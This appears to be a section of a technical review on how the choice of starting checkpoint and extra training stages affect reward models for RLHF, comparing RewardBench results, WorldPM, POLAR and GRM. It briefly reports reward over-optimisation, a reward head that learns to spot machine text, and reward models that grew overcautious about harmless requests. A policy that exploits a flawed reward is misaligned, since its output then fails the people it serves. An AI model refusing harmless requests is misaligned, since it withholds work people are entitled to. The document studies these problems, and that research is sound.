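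Builders who use other people's models often have a wider choice, because many developers publish both a base and an instruct version. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) chose the instruct versions of Google's Gemma and of Mistral 7B for a widely shared open-source recipe. They did not compare these with the base versions, but one of their results is relevant to what an aligned checkpoint contributes. They trained a reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma instruct model on 250,000 comparisons about general chat. On the safety pairs in RewardBench, it picked the better answer 39% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Roughly doubling the general comparisons raised this to 45%. Adding 30,000 comparisons about safety raised it to 80%.

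So until the comparisons covered safety, the reward model made little use of whatever Gemma had learned about unsafe requests in post-training. This fits the update formula from Razin and colleagues, in which a starting checkpoint can supply a useful feature, but the comparisons determine whether the head gives it any weight.

Popularity is poor evidence for whether to start from a base or an aligned model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* reports that more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 came from the Llama 3 family, but builders tend to copy whatever is already at the top. Leaderboard names also omit the training stage. For example, the name of the best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, includes the family and size but not whether the initial weights were base or instruct.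 Practice also varies, and NVIDIA built its HelpSteer2 reward models on base models.

### A controlled comparison of starting checkpoints

Malik and colleagues ran the most careful published comparison, using their own benchmark, RewardBench 2. Its prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, fall into six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors, according to two language models |
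| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets a checkable condition, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, where the others answer a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally correct answers |

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones. Suppose the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow" and the reward model gives red 3, green 1 and brown 0.5. The order is correct, but the gap between red and green is four times the gap between green and brown, so the reward model loses marks. A policy trained with it would learn to say "red" more than to avoid "brown". The overall score is the plain average of the six domains,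 so each Ties prompt counts for almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

The team trained 120 scalar reward models, varying the starting checkpoint, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the data itself. They used two collections of comparisons: about 270,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 project, with GPT-4o as the judge, and 80,000 that the Skywork team had selected from existing datasets. These are the scores of the best reward model from each checkpoint after training on both collections. The Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 checkpoints have 8 billion parameters and the Qwen 2.5 ones 7 billion:

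| Domain | Llama base | Tülu SFT | Tülu DPO | Tülu RL | Llama Instruct | Qwen base | Qwen Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Instructions | 36.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| Maths | 61.2 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Focus | 83.2 | 88.9 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
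| Ties | 54.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| Average | 64.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 73.3 |

The RL checkpoint is the finished Tülu 3 model. The Allen Institute made it by training the DPO model further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models.

Every post-trained checkpoint beat its own base model on average. Llama Instruct scored 7.9 points higher than Llama base, and Qwen Instruct scored 5.1 points higher than Qwen base. Across the successive Tülu checkpoints, SFT added 3.3 points, DPO added 0.5, and reinforcement learning added nothing.

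The gains behind these averages are uneven. Ties alone accounts for nearly half of Llama Instruct's lead over its base model and more than half of Qwen Instruct's. Without Ties, the leads shrink to 5.1 and 2.7 points. The Ties score is also unstable. The same Qwen Instruct checkpoint scored 56.0 on Ties after training on the Skywork comparisons, 62.4 after the Tülu ones and 87.6 after both.

Still, on Ties, the reward models built from instruct checkpoints had weaker arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, relative to the gap between right and wrong answers, than those built from base models. One might expect the opposite, because preference tuning tends to narrow a model's answers.

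Precise instruction following improved by 8.2 points in both families, which is 13 more prompts out of 160. The argument for instruction training predicts a gain most clearly in this domain. But even the better reward models got fewer than half of these prompts right, so a judge can start from a model trained to follow instructions and still be bad at detecting when an answer breaks one.

Knowledge and reasoning changed less between Llama base and Llama Instruct, with factuality rising by 2.3 points and maths by 0.5. On maths, model family mattered more than training stage. The Qwen base model judged maths better than any Llama checkpoint of similar size, and slightly better than a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu SFT model (68.3 against 67.8). This is consistent with the premise of Meta's argument in *Llama 2*, that a reward model's knowledge comes largely from pretraining.

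Some results favour less-trained checkpoints. Llama base scored 61.2 on maths, compared with 57.9 for Tülu SFT, but that difference is six questions out of 183, and the same SFT checkpoint scored 62.3 after training on the Tülu comparisons alone. These results give little reason to think that SFT damaged mathematical judgement.

Qwen base beat Qwen Instruct on safety by 83.1 to 79.8, or 15 prompts out of 450, while Llama Instruct beat Llama base by 6.9 points. The effect of post-training for safety evidently differs between models. Safety scores are also harder to interpret because in each item one response declines and three comply, so a reward model that favoured refusals indiscriminately would do well. Lower scores could therefore mean that a reward model has become worse at recognising unsafe requests, or only that it favours refusals less.

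### Whether DPO added anything

The gain of half a point from DPO is too small to trust. Malik and colleagues list pairs of reward models with the same checkpoint, data, learning rate and number of passes whose scores differ by about a point. The effect also changes sign with the comparisons:

| Comparisons used | Tülu SFT | Tülu DPO | Tülu RL | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu only | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
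| Skywork only | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 70.5 |
| Both | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

With either collection alone, the SFT checkpoint did better than the DPO and RL checkpoints. The domain scores are also inconsistent. Between SFT and DPO, the safety score fell from 89.8 to 86.0 with both collections, which looks like the alignment tax, but rose from 88.0 to 90.4 with the Skywork comparisons alone and barely changed with the Tülu ones alone.

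The design also makes it hard to tell what DPO adds. The Allen Institute had already trained the DPO checkpoint on the same Tülu comparisons that the team then used for the reward models, so a reward model started from that checkpoint may not have gained much from training on them again.

Because of the overlap, two of the reward models had learned from the same preference pairs by the end of training. One started from the DPO checkpoint, was trained on Skywork's pairs, and scored 66.0. The other started from the SFT checkpoint, was trained on both the Skywork and Tülu pairs, and scored 68.2. In this case, training the reward model directly on the Tülu pairs worked better than starting from a checkpoint that had learned from them through DPO.

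Reporting the best run from each checkpoint biases the comparison toward checkpoints with more runs, because they have more chances at a lucky score. The team did most of its early tuning on Tülu SFT, which may inflate that checkpoint's score. Tuning can matter more than the checkpoint. On the Tülu comparisons, reward models from Tülu SFT scored from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes. The team ran a separate search for the base models, so bad settings probably don't explain why those models came last in their families.

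These doubts don't apply to Llama Instruct's lead over Tülu SFT, which ranged from 3.8 to 5.9 points across the three sets of comparisons. Llama Instruct also led at 70 billion parameters, by 76.1 to 72.2, and its 8-billion-parameter version matched the 70-billion-parameter Tülu SFT. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so something in Meta's post-training produced a better judge than the Allen Institute's instruction training did. But Meta used different instruction data and answers selected by a reward model, as well as several rounds of DPO, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

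The top Skywork reward model scored 84.1, while its predecessor of the same family and size scored 73.1. That 11-point gain is larger than the whole gap between Llama base and Llama Instruct, and most of it probably came from Skywork's data and training method.

### The same checkpoints with far less data

A team at the University of Southern California tested most of the same checkpoints in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, with a very different setup. They used the small HelpSteer2 dataset, which has about 10,000 examples. Their main comparison of training stages used regression, as NVIDIA's reward models had, with a head that predicts five human ratings of each answer. A matrix *W* turns the hidden representation into the five predictions, and training minimises their squared distance to the vector *a* of human ratings:

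$$L = \lVert W h_{x,y} - a \rVert^2$$

The team then used a weighted sum of the five ratings as the reward, searching for the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. They tested each reward model on the original RewardBench, where it has to pick the better of two answers and guessing scores 50%.

| Starting checkpoint | Score | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
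| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 72.9 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B (after RL) | 80.2 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Hermes 3 8B (SFT and DPO) | 81.1 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |

SFT raised the score by 11.3 points, from 72.9 to 84.2. The 15.5% gain the paper reports is relative to the base model's score. Most of the gain came from Safety and Chat Hard. Chat Hard consists of pairs in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one, and the reward model initialised from the base model scored close to chance on it. On ordinary chat, every checkpoint did well and post-training made almost no difference.

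The stages after SFT lowered the scores, DPO by 2.6 points and reinforcement learning by another 1.4. Reasoning fell most, from 85.8 to 80.1 and then to 78.5, slightly below the base model. The researchers suggest that alignment training slightly degrades other capabilities. They were surprised that Reasoning fell after a reinforcement learning stage that targeted maths, but 69% of the pairs in that category are about code, so a drop in code could hide an improvement in maths. RewardBench 2 has no domain for code, which may be why Malik and colleagues saw no comparable fall.

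Preference tuning doesn't always do this. Llama Instruct had also been through DPO, and its reward model scored 84.7 on reasoning, well above the base model. Hermes 3, another tuned version of the same Llama weights, scored 74.0 after SFT and DPO, well below it. The paper doesn't separate the effects of DPO and the instruction data for either model.

The team also trained reward models from the tuned checkpoints with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on pairs. Scores again fell after SFT, from 62.1 to 58.6 with DPO and 58.8 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning fell by 11.6 points between SFT and DPO, but chat rose from 65.4 to 76.5. These scores are low, and the team reports more overfitting and instability with this method, so their agreement with the earlier results is weak evidence. There is no Bradley-Terry result for the base model, so the evidence for a large gain from SFT comes from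 one base model, one type of loss and one small dataset.

That small dataset may explain why the gain was so large. With about 10,000 examples, starting from Tülu SFT instead of Llama base closed 42% of the gap to a perfect score. When Malik and colleagues used 350,000 comparisons, the same change of checkpoint closed 9%. The two teams used different benchmarks and losses, which could account for some of the difference, but the gain should also shrink with more data if instruction training partly makes up for a shortage of comparisons. A reward model that starts from a base model has to learn what it means for an answer to comply with a request, and it can learn much more of that from 350,000 comparisons than from 10,000 examples.

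Starting from an instruct checkpoint does not guarantee a good result either. The main part of the study compared 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Among those with at least 6 billion, regression scores ranged from 72.2 for an early model from 01.AI to 88.1 for Gemma 2 9B. The 01.AI model and one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models scored slightly below the Llama 3.1 *base* model. In each size group, replacing the Llama 3 chat model with the best alternative improved the score by 3% to 14%.

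The researchers also asked whether a builder could predict these scores without training 40 reward models. Scores on several standard language-model tests had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model quality. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples designed to fool models. No single test reliably picked out the top few models, but a combination of five measures did better: two coding tests, a test of recognising hateful text, a test of following instructions, and the number of parameters. Adding an estimate of each model's pretraining data cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%, though extra predictors will usually improve the fit when there are only 40 models. These correlations support the view that a reward model inherits a broad set of abilities, including following instructions.

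### An earlier result that went the other way

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) provided some evidence against starting from an instruction-tuned model. It compared Meta's original LLaMA 7B with Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 answers written by a version of GPT-3. Alpaca had instruction training but no preference tuning, so the comparison directly tests SFT.

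The team first trained reward models from both checkpoints on about 91,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, adding comparisons from two other sources in some runs. They then fine-tuned the reward models on preferences specific to four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. For these preferences, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 prompts in the voice of someone from each domain, and labelled the answer in the target domain's voice as the preferred one. For example, the reward model for literature and art was trained to score a poet's answer above a manager's.

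Alpaca did worse than LLaMA, which surprised Cheng and colleagues. When they trained on all the comparisons, Alpaca trailed on every general test set. After the domain training, the LLaMA reward models averaged 83.1% accuracy and the Alpaca ones 80.4%. Alpaca's reward models also lost general accuracy faster during the domain training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's answers.

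Alpaca fell behind LLaMA only after the longer course of training. When the team skipped the general comparisons and trained directly on the domain preferences, the checkpoints tied at 77.9%. Including the general comparisons raised LLaMA's score by 5.2 points and Alpaca's by 2.4. Early in training on the helpful and harmless comparisons, Alpaca was also clearly ahead on the test sets from the two other sources, though LLaMA caught up later. As in the 2025 studies, instruction training helped most when the reward model had seen few comparisons.

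Alpaca had also been fine-tuned on the prompts used for the domain preferences, and the rejected answers included ones it had learned to reproduce. This familiarity could have made the rejected answers easier to spot or interfered with learning, and it's hard to guess which. It doesn't explain why Alpaca also fell behind on the helpful and harmless test set, which came from a different source.

The Alpaca result is a warning that narrow instruction training can leave a checkpoint worse for this purpose than the base model, though Alpaca is a poor guide to later SFT models, which learn from more varied examples. Developers don't usually select SFT checkpoints with judging in mind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI picked InstructGPT's final SFT models by how highly a reward model scored their answers, because this predicted human preference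 better than the loss on held-out text did. That is a sensible way to choose a model that writes well, but it doesn't ensure that the model will be a good starting point for a judge.

### Which part of post-training helps

The benefit of post-training seems to come from instruction training. On the Tülu series of checkpoints, the only one where both 2025 studies could test each stage, SFT improved the reward model under both setups, while the effect of preference tuning ranged from a small gain to a moderate loss. Post-training as a whole also helped most clearly on tasks that depend on understanding the request, such as checking an explicit condition or noticing a subtly unresponsive answer. These are the tasks where instruction training should help if the argument for it is right.

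The main reason to hesitate is that Llama Instruct clearly outperformed Tülu SFT in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, perhaps partly because of preference tuning. In the regression results of *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, however, Tülu SFT was a point ahead. Meta's recipe also blurs the distinction between instruction training and preference tuning. A reward model selected some of the SFT examples, so information about human preferences reached the model before any DPO.

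For a developer with its own pipeline, a broadly trained SFT checkpoint is a better default than the base model, and there is no good evidence that waiting for the DPO checkpoint helps. A builder who relies on published weights may find only a base and an instruct version, and the instruct version is the safer choice at around 8 billion parameters. The choice could matter a great deal with a few thousand comparisons but matters less with several hundred thousand, which suggests that a builder could also make up for a weak starting point by finding more comparisons, even cheap ones.

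## The case for a separate training stage before the preference data

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and most post-training teaches it to write good answers, but neither is designed to teach it to judge answers. Some researchers therefore train the reward model broadly on cheap comparisons before training it on expensive human ones. Others add no new stage and try to preserve the checkpoint's broad knowledge while training the reward head.

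### Preference-model pretraining

In 2021, Askell and colleagues added a stage they called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on the final comparisons. The comparisons for this stage came from public websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question, ranked mainly by votes. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads, also ranked by votes. The other 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, and each matched a vandalised section with the version that editors restored.

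The loss has two parts:

$$L = \lambda \, L_{BT} + \mu \, L_{LM}$$

The first term of the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the language-modelling loss on the better text of each pair, so the model keeps training on next-word prediction while it learns to score. Askell and colleagues set both weights to 1.

The extra stage helped consistently only when it combined the comparison loss with the language-modelling loss. With the comparison loss alone, it helped when the final dataset was very small but eventually made the reward model worse than skipping the stage. The language-modelling loss alone made little difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on comparisons picks up trivial cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that also having to predict text forces it to use richer features.

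They also changed the form of the comparisons. If answer *A* had beaten answer *B*, the model had to score *A* labelled "GOOD" above *A* labelled "BAD", and *B* labelled "BAD" above *B* labelled "GOOD", rather than score *A* above *B*. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, reward models pretrained this way were about 5 points more accurate than those pretrained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

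The likely reason is that rankings from a forum can conflict with the rankings a builder eventually wants, and a model that has learned a firm ordering must first unlearn it. Askell and colleagues tested this with invented symbols, pretraining models on scrambled versions of an ordering and then fine-tuning them on the correct one. The more scrambled the first ordering was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed, and past a certain point it did worse than a model that had skipped the pretraining stage. Pretraining on comparisons can therefore hurt performance if they disagree enough with the final ones.

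The team fine-tuned the resulting models on comparisons of summaries, HellaSwag and five sets of questions about ethics. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. Instruction training also helps most when there are few comparisons. In both cases, this is probably because a reward model trained on more comparisons can learn the same general things from them.

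### Scaling the stage to 15 million comparisons

These experiments did not establish how far the approach scales or whether it helps on tests unlike the fine-tuning data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines both questions using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

To choose a forum, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three. On RewardBench, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. Most of the benchmark has nothing to do with mathematics, yet a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so what these models learned from the votes was not tied to the topic.

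The team then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange by sampling two replies to a question and labelling the one with the higher net vote as preferred. They trained each model on every pair once, in batches of 10,000. Unlike Askell and colleagues, they kept the original rankings and used only the Bradley-Terry loss. During training, they measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

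On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but wrong or off topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, the results depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none, the 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all. On subjective tests, which record what particular people or GPT-4 preferred, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise at every model size.

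To see whether the stage helps a finished reward model, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without it on three preference datasets. The table gives average accuracy on eight objective tests, after a correction for length and formatting:

| Fine-tuning data | 7B without stage | 7B with stage | 72B without stage | 72B with stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
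| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

The gain was largest with the smallest dataset, as in 2021. At both model sizes, a model trained with the forum stage and 7,000 preference pairs did better than one trained on 100,000 pairs without it. But a model trained on 800,000 pairs without the forum stage did better than one trained on 7,000 pairs with it, so 15 million forum votes were no substitute for a large set of purpose-made comparisons.

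The gains were smaller on a test of human preference built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The 72-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.8 to 66.7 with HelpSteer2 and from 68.1 to 68.9 with RLHFlow.

Using reward models with the extra stage also produced better policies. Wang and colleagues used each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, trained on the same in-house preferences, to train a policy by reinforcement learning. On an in-house coding test, the policy scored 64.5 with the reward model that had been through the extra stage and 56.6 with the other. The scores in mathematics were 62.4 and 60.1, and those on AlpacaEval, a public test of chat quality, were practically equal. This evidence is more useful than benchmark accuracy, which predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly, but it comes from one pair of training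 runs.

### Pretraining without better or worse

Forum votes reflect the voters' ideas of quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single idea of quality is a sound basis for pretraining, because there is often an opposite standard that reverses the ranking. For example, someone who wants brevity and someone who wants detail will rank the same answers in opposite orders. The paper's method, POLAR, leaves quality out of pretraining and instead trains the reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same policy.

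They begin with a large pool of language models that differ in size and architecture. For each prompt *x*, they sample two answers, *a₁* and *a₂*, from one model and a third, *b*, from another. The reward model reads the prompt with a *pair* of answers and gives the pair one score. It has to score the matching pair higher:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

No human labels anything at this stage, so the supply of training data is limited only by the cost of generating it.

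The justification for this stage is the link between rewards and probabilities that implicit reward models also use. Apart from constants, a reward is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the ideal policy and its probability under the starting policy. A model that can measure how far apart two policies are has therefore learned something close to a reward, and the builder can supply the target policy later.

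Human judgement enters in fine-tuning, when people rank three answers from the same model. The reward model learns to score the pair of best and second-best answers above the pair of best and worst. During reinforcement learning, it compares each new answer with a reference answer that people are known to like and gives a higher reward the closer the two are.

Dou and colleagues trained versions of POLAR with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model picked the preferred answer 81.0% of the time on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for the strongest earlier reward models they tested, and 85.5% of the time in creative writing, compared with 57.9%. On average, the larger model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 points. Training Llama 3.1 8B with POLAR raised its average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3.

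These differences are large, but they don't measure the effect of the pretraining stage alone. POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt it scores, unlike an ordinary scalar reward model. If the reference solves a physics problem correctly, checking another solution against it is far easier than judging that solution on its own. The comparison with WorldPM therefore mixes the benefit of the new stage with the benefit of seeing a good answer. The method is also of limited use for prompts where nobody can supply a good answer.

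POLAR does have one advantage over forum data, because its training text resembles what a reward model will later judge. Askell and colleagues had already seen signs that this matters. When they replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with model-written text, the stage helped more on HellaSwag and summaries, both of which contain model-written text.

### Protecting the checkpoint's features

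Another way to keep a reward model broad is to stop preference training from damaging the features it starts with. The risk comes from the new reward head, whose weights *u* are random at first. When the builder trains all the weights, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two answers' hidden representations are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{x,y^+}} = -g\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{x,y^-}} = g\,u$$

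where *g* is again the probability that the model had put on the wrong choice. So each step pulls the chosen answer's representation along *u* and pushes the rejected one's the other way. Early in training, *u* points nowhere in particular, and the backbone shifts in directions that have little to do with quality.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, counter this by keeping the unembedding matrix that builders normally discard. Their model, called GRM and unrelated to *GRAM*, has two heads on the same backbone. One predicts the reward, and the other goes on predicting text:

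$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{reward} + \alpha \, L_{text}$$

They tried three text losses. The simplest rewards the model for giving the chosen answer *y⁺* a high probability:

$$L_{text} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(y^+|x)\big)$$

The other two are versions of DPO. All three worked about equally well with 400,000 comparisons, but the simplest worked best with 40,000. The simplest one's text loss has a weight *α* of only 0.01. Removing that loss or raising its weight to 0.1 gave worse results on unfamiliar data.

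Yang and colleagues derive these losses by requiring the reward model to fit the comparisons even when an adversarial policy is optimised to maximise reward. The derivation gives a text loss on that policy's probabilities. They then replace the policy with the second head, a practical shortcut that the derivation does not strictly justify, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

Those experiments start from the instruct version of Google's Gemma 2B and train on different amounts of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. The first column of scores is accuracy on unseen comparisons from that collection. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench records human judgements of chatbot answers. Both have different prompts and answers from the training data.

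| Comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | GRM, pretraining text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
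| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, pretraining text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary training did better than freezing the backbone on familiar data but worse on HHH-Alignment, as we would expect if it had damaged the backbone's features. With more data, ordinary training did better on both unfamiliar tests. The frozen model hardly improved between 8,000 and 400,000 comparisons, so the checkpoint's original features were not enough, and preference training has to change them. The text loss seems to limit the damage this causes.

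The rows for pretraining text help explain why GRM works. Instead of the chosen answers, the second head in this variant trains on ordinary documents, such as web pages and books, in the same quantity as the comparisons. With 400,000 comparisons, the variant did as well as the standard version, which suggests that maintaining general text prediction is enough. With 40,000, it gained 4.2 points over ordinary training on HHH-Alignment, compared with 8.4 for the standard version. When comparisons are scarce, some of the improvement probably comes from learning to write the preferred answers.

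The text loss also helped larger models. In reward models initialised from Mistral 7B Instruct, it raised the RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 training comparisons and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. A version built on Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. GRM also reduced over-optimisation in both best-of-*n* sampling and PPO.

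The text loss in GRM resembles the one Askell and colleagues added to their pretraining stage in 2021. In both cases, features learned from comparisons alone transferred poorly, and continued training on text prediction corrected this. WorldPM is a partial exception because it transferred well without a text loss.

### Length bias and other borrowed tastes

The amount of data may explain that exception. On Stack Exchange, longer replies tend to get somewhat more votes, so a model can predict some votes from length alone. Very early in training, WorldPM was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With further training, accuracy rose slowly on the second group and held steady on the first. The models' scores always followed length more closely than the votes did, but the difference shrank with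 more data and larger models.

The forum stage considerably improved the finished reward models. On OffsetBias, a test in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8% without the forum stage and 82.4% with it. After a correction for style, the scores were 78.9% and 86.6%. The correction shrank the gap from 18.6 points to 7.7, which suggests that much of the improvement came from relying less on style. This is useful in practice because builders deploy the uncorrected model.

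Length is the easiest bias to measure, and others may persist. Wang and colleagues think the results on subjective tests stayed flat partly because their models came to favour concise answers, while many chatbot users and AI judges prefer long ones. They also found that later training made the models more cautious about harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

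They tried to clean the forum data by discarding pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 on Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 on Stack Exchange. They then trained models on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs alone. The model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement scored 15.8%, so reversing its rankings would have given 84.2%.

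Wang and colleagues argue for keeping such pairs because they see them as real human preferences, and see filtering as a way of copying another reward model's preferences. Their concern about filtering is fair, but a model that is wrong 84% of the time has learned a consistent rule that conflicts with the benchmark, and the experiment with scrambled symbols showed how such conflicts can increase the amount of fine-tuning data needed later. Filtering had little effect on the full Stack Exchange set, which suggests that the conflicting pairs did limited damage there, but they evidently did a great deal of damage on Quora.

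### Whether the stage replaces the choice of checkpoint

If the extra stage supplied everything a judge needs, it would not matter whether a builder started from a base or an aligned model. The direct test would be to run the same stage from both versions of one model, but none of the three teams did this. Askell and colleagues started from pretrained models, and Yang and colleagues used only instruct checkpoints. Wang and colleagues describe their starting checkpoints simply as Qwen2.5, which is Alibaba's name for the base models, and report no runs from the instruct versions.

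Indirect evidence suggests that the choice still matters for smaller models. Instruction training helps a reward model most in checking whether an answer did what the user asked. WorldPM's fine-tuning results include a test of this, using pairs in which only one answer satisfies the stated conditions, so guessing would score 50%. At 7 billion parameters, the forum stage changed the score from 58.8% to 57.3% with HelpSteer2, from 57.4% to 57.0% with UltraFeedback and from 62.1% to 62.4% with RLHFlow. The model learned almost nothing about following instructions from 15 million forum votes, perhaps because few Stack Exchange questions set conditions on the form of the answer. At 72 billion parameters, the stage raised the score by 4.4 points with HelpSteer2.

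The stage also doesn't make up for a less capable starting model. With HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model led the 7-billion one on the eight objective tests by 2.4 points without the stage and 5.0 points with it. A stronger checkpoint gains more from the same forum data, at least when the preference dataset that follows is small.

If anything, GRM makes the starting checkpoint matter more, because it is designed to preserve what the checkpoint has learned. That includes leanings the builder may not want, such as the values that Christian and colleagues found to differ between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma.

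The methods also differ widely in how much data and compute they need. WorldPM's 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, around 0.2% of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1. That is a small addition for a company that pretrains its own models and can reuse the result for every later reward model, but a team that only wanted to fine-tune on 7,000 comparisons would have to train on about 2,000 times as many pairs. Training on 5 million pairs already brought substantial gains, so a builder could stop earlier. POLAR also requires generating answers from a large pool of models and finding references. GRM needs no additional data, and Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version on 40,000 comparisons in about 94 GPU-hours by updating only a small set of added weights.

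Starting from an instruct checkpoint and adding a text loss during reward training is sensible for a builder with a modest budget and a model of around 8 billion parameters. It is cheap, and Yang and colleagues tested the text loss on an instruct checkpoint. A separate training stage on forum data makes more sense for a developer with a much larger model and few human comparisons, especially if the reward model will judge technical answers.

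## When broad generalisation matters more than fit to human preferences

A builder comparing starting checkpoints has to decide what the reward model should be accurate about. *Fit* is its agreement with held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, where the same labelers judge similar answers to similar prompts. *Breadth* is its accuracy on new kinds of prompt, on answers from policies it has never scored, and on factual questions where labelers can be wrong.

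A reward model can fit its training data well without generalising. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an extreme case from image captioning. A reward head on a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs that always ranked a person's caption above the policy's caption of the same image. A model can fit such pairs just by recognising machine-written text. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, the head picked the better one only 36% of the time, worse than chance. In all four settings tested, it also chose captions with more hallucinations than random selection did.

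Builders usually measure how well a reward model fits held-out human comparisons, because those are the data they have. Broad generalisation matters more once the model is used in reinforcement learning, because training moves the policy towards lengths, formats and phrasings that were rare in the comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers.

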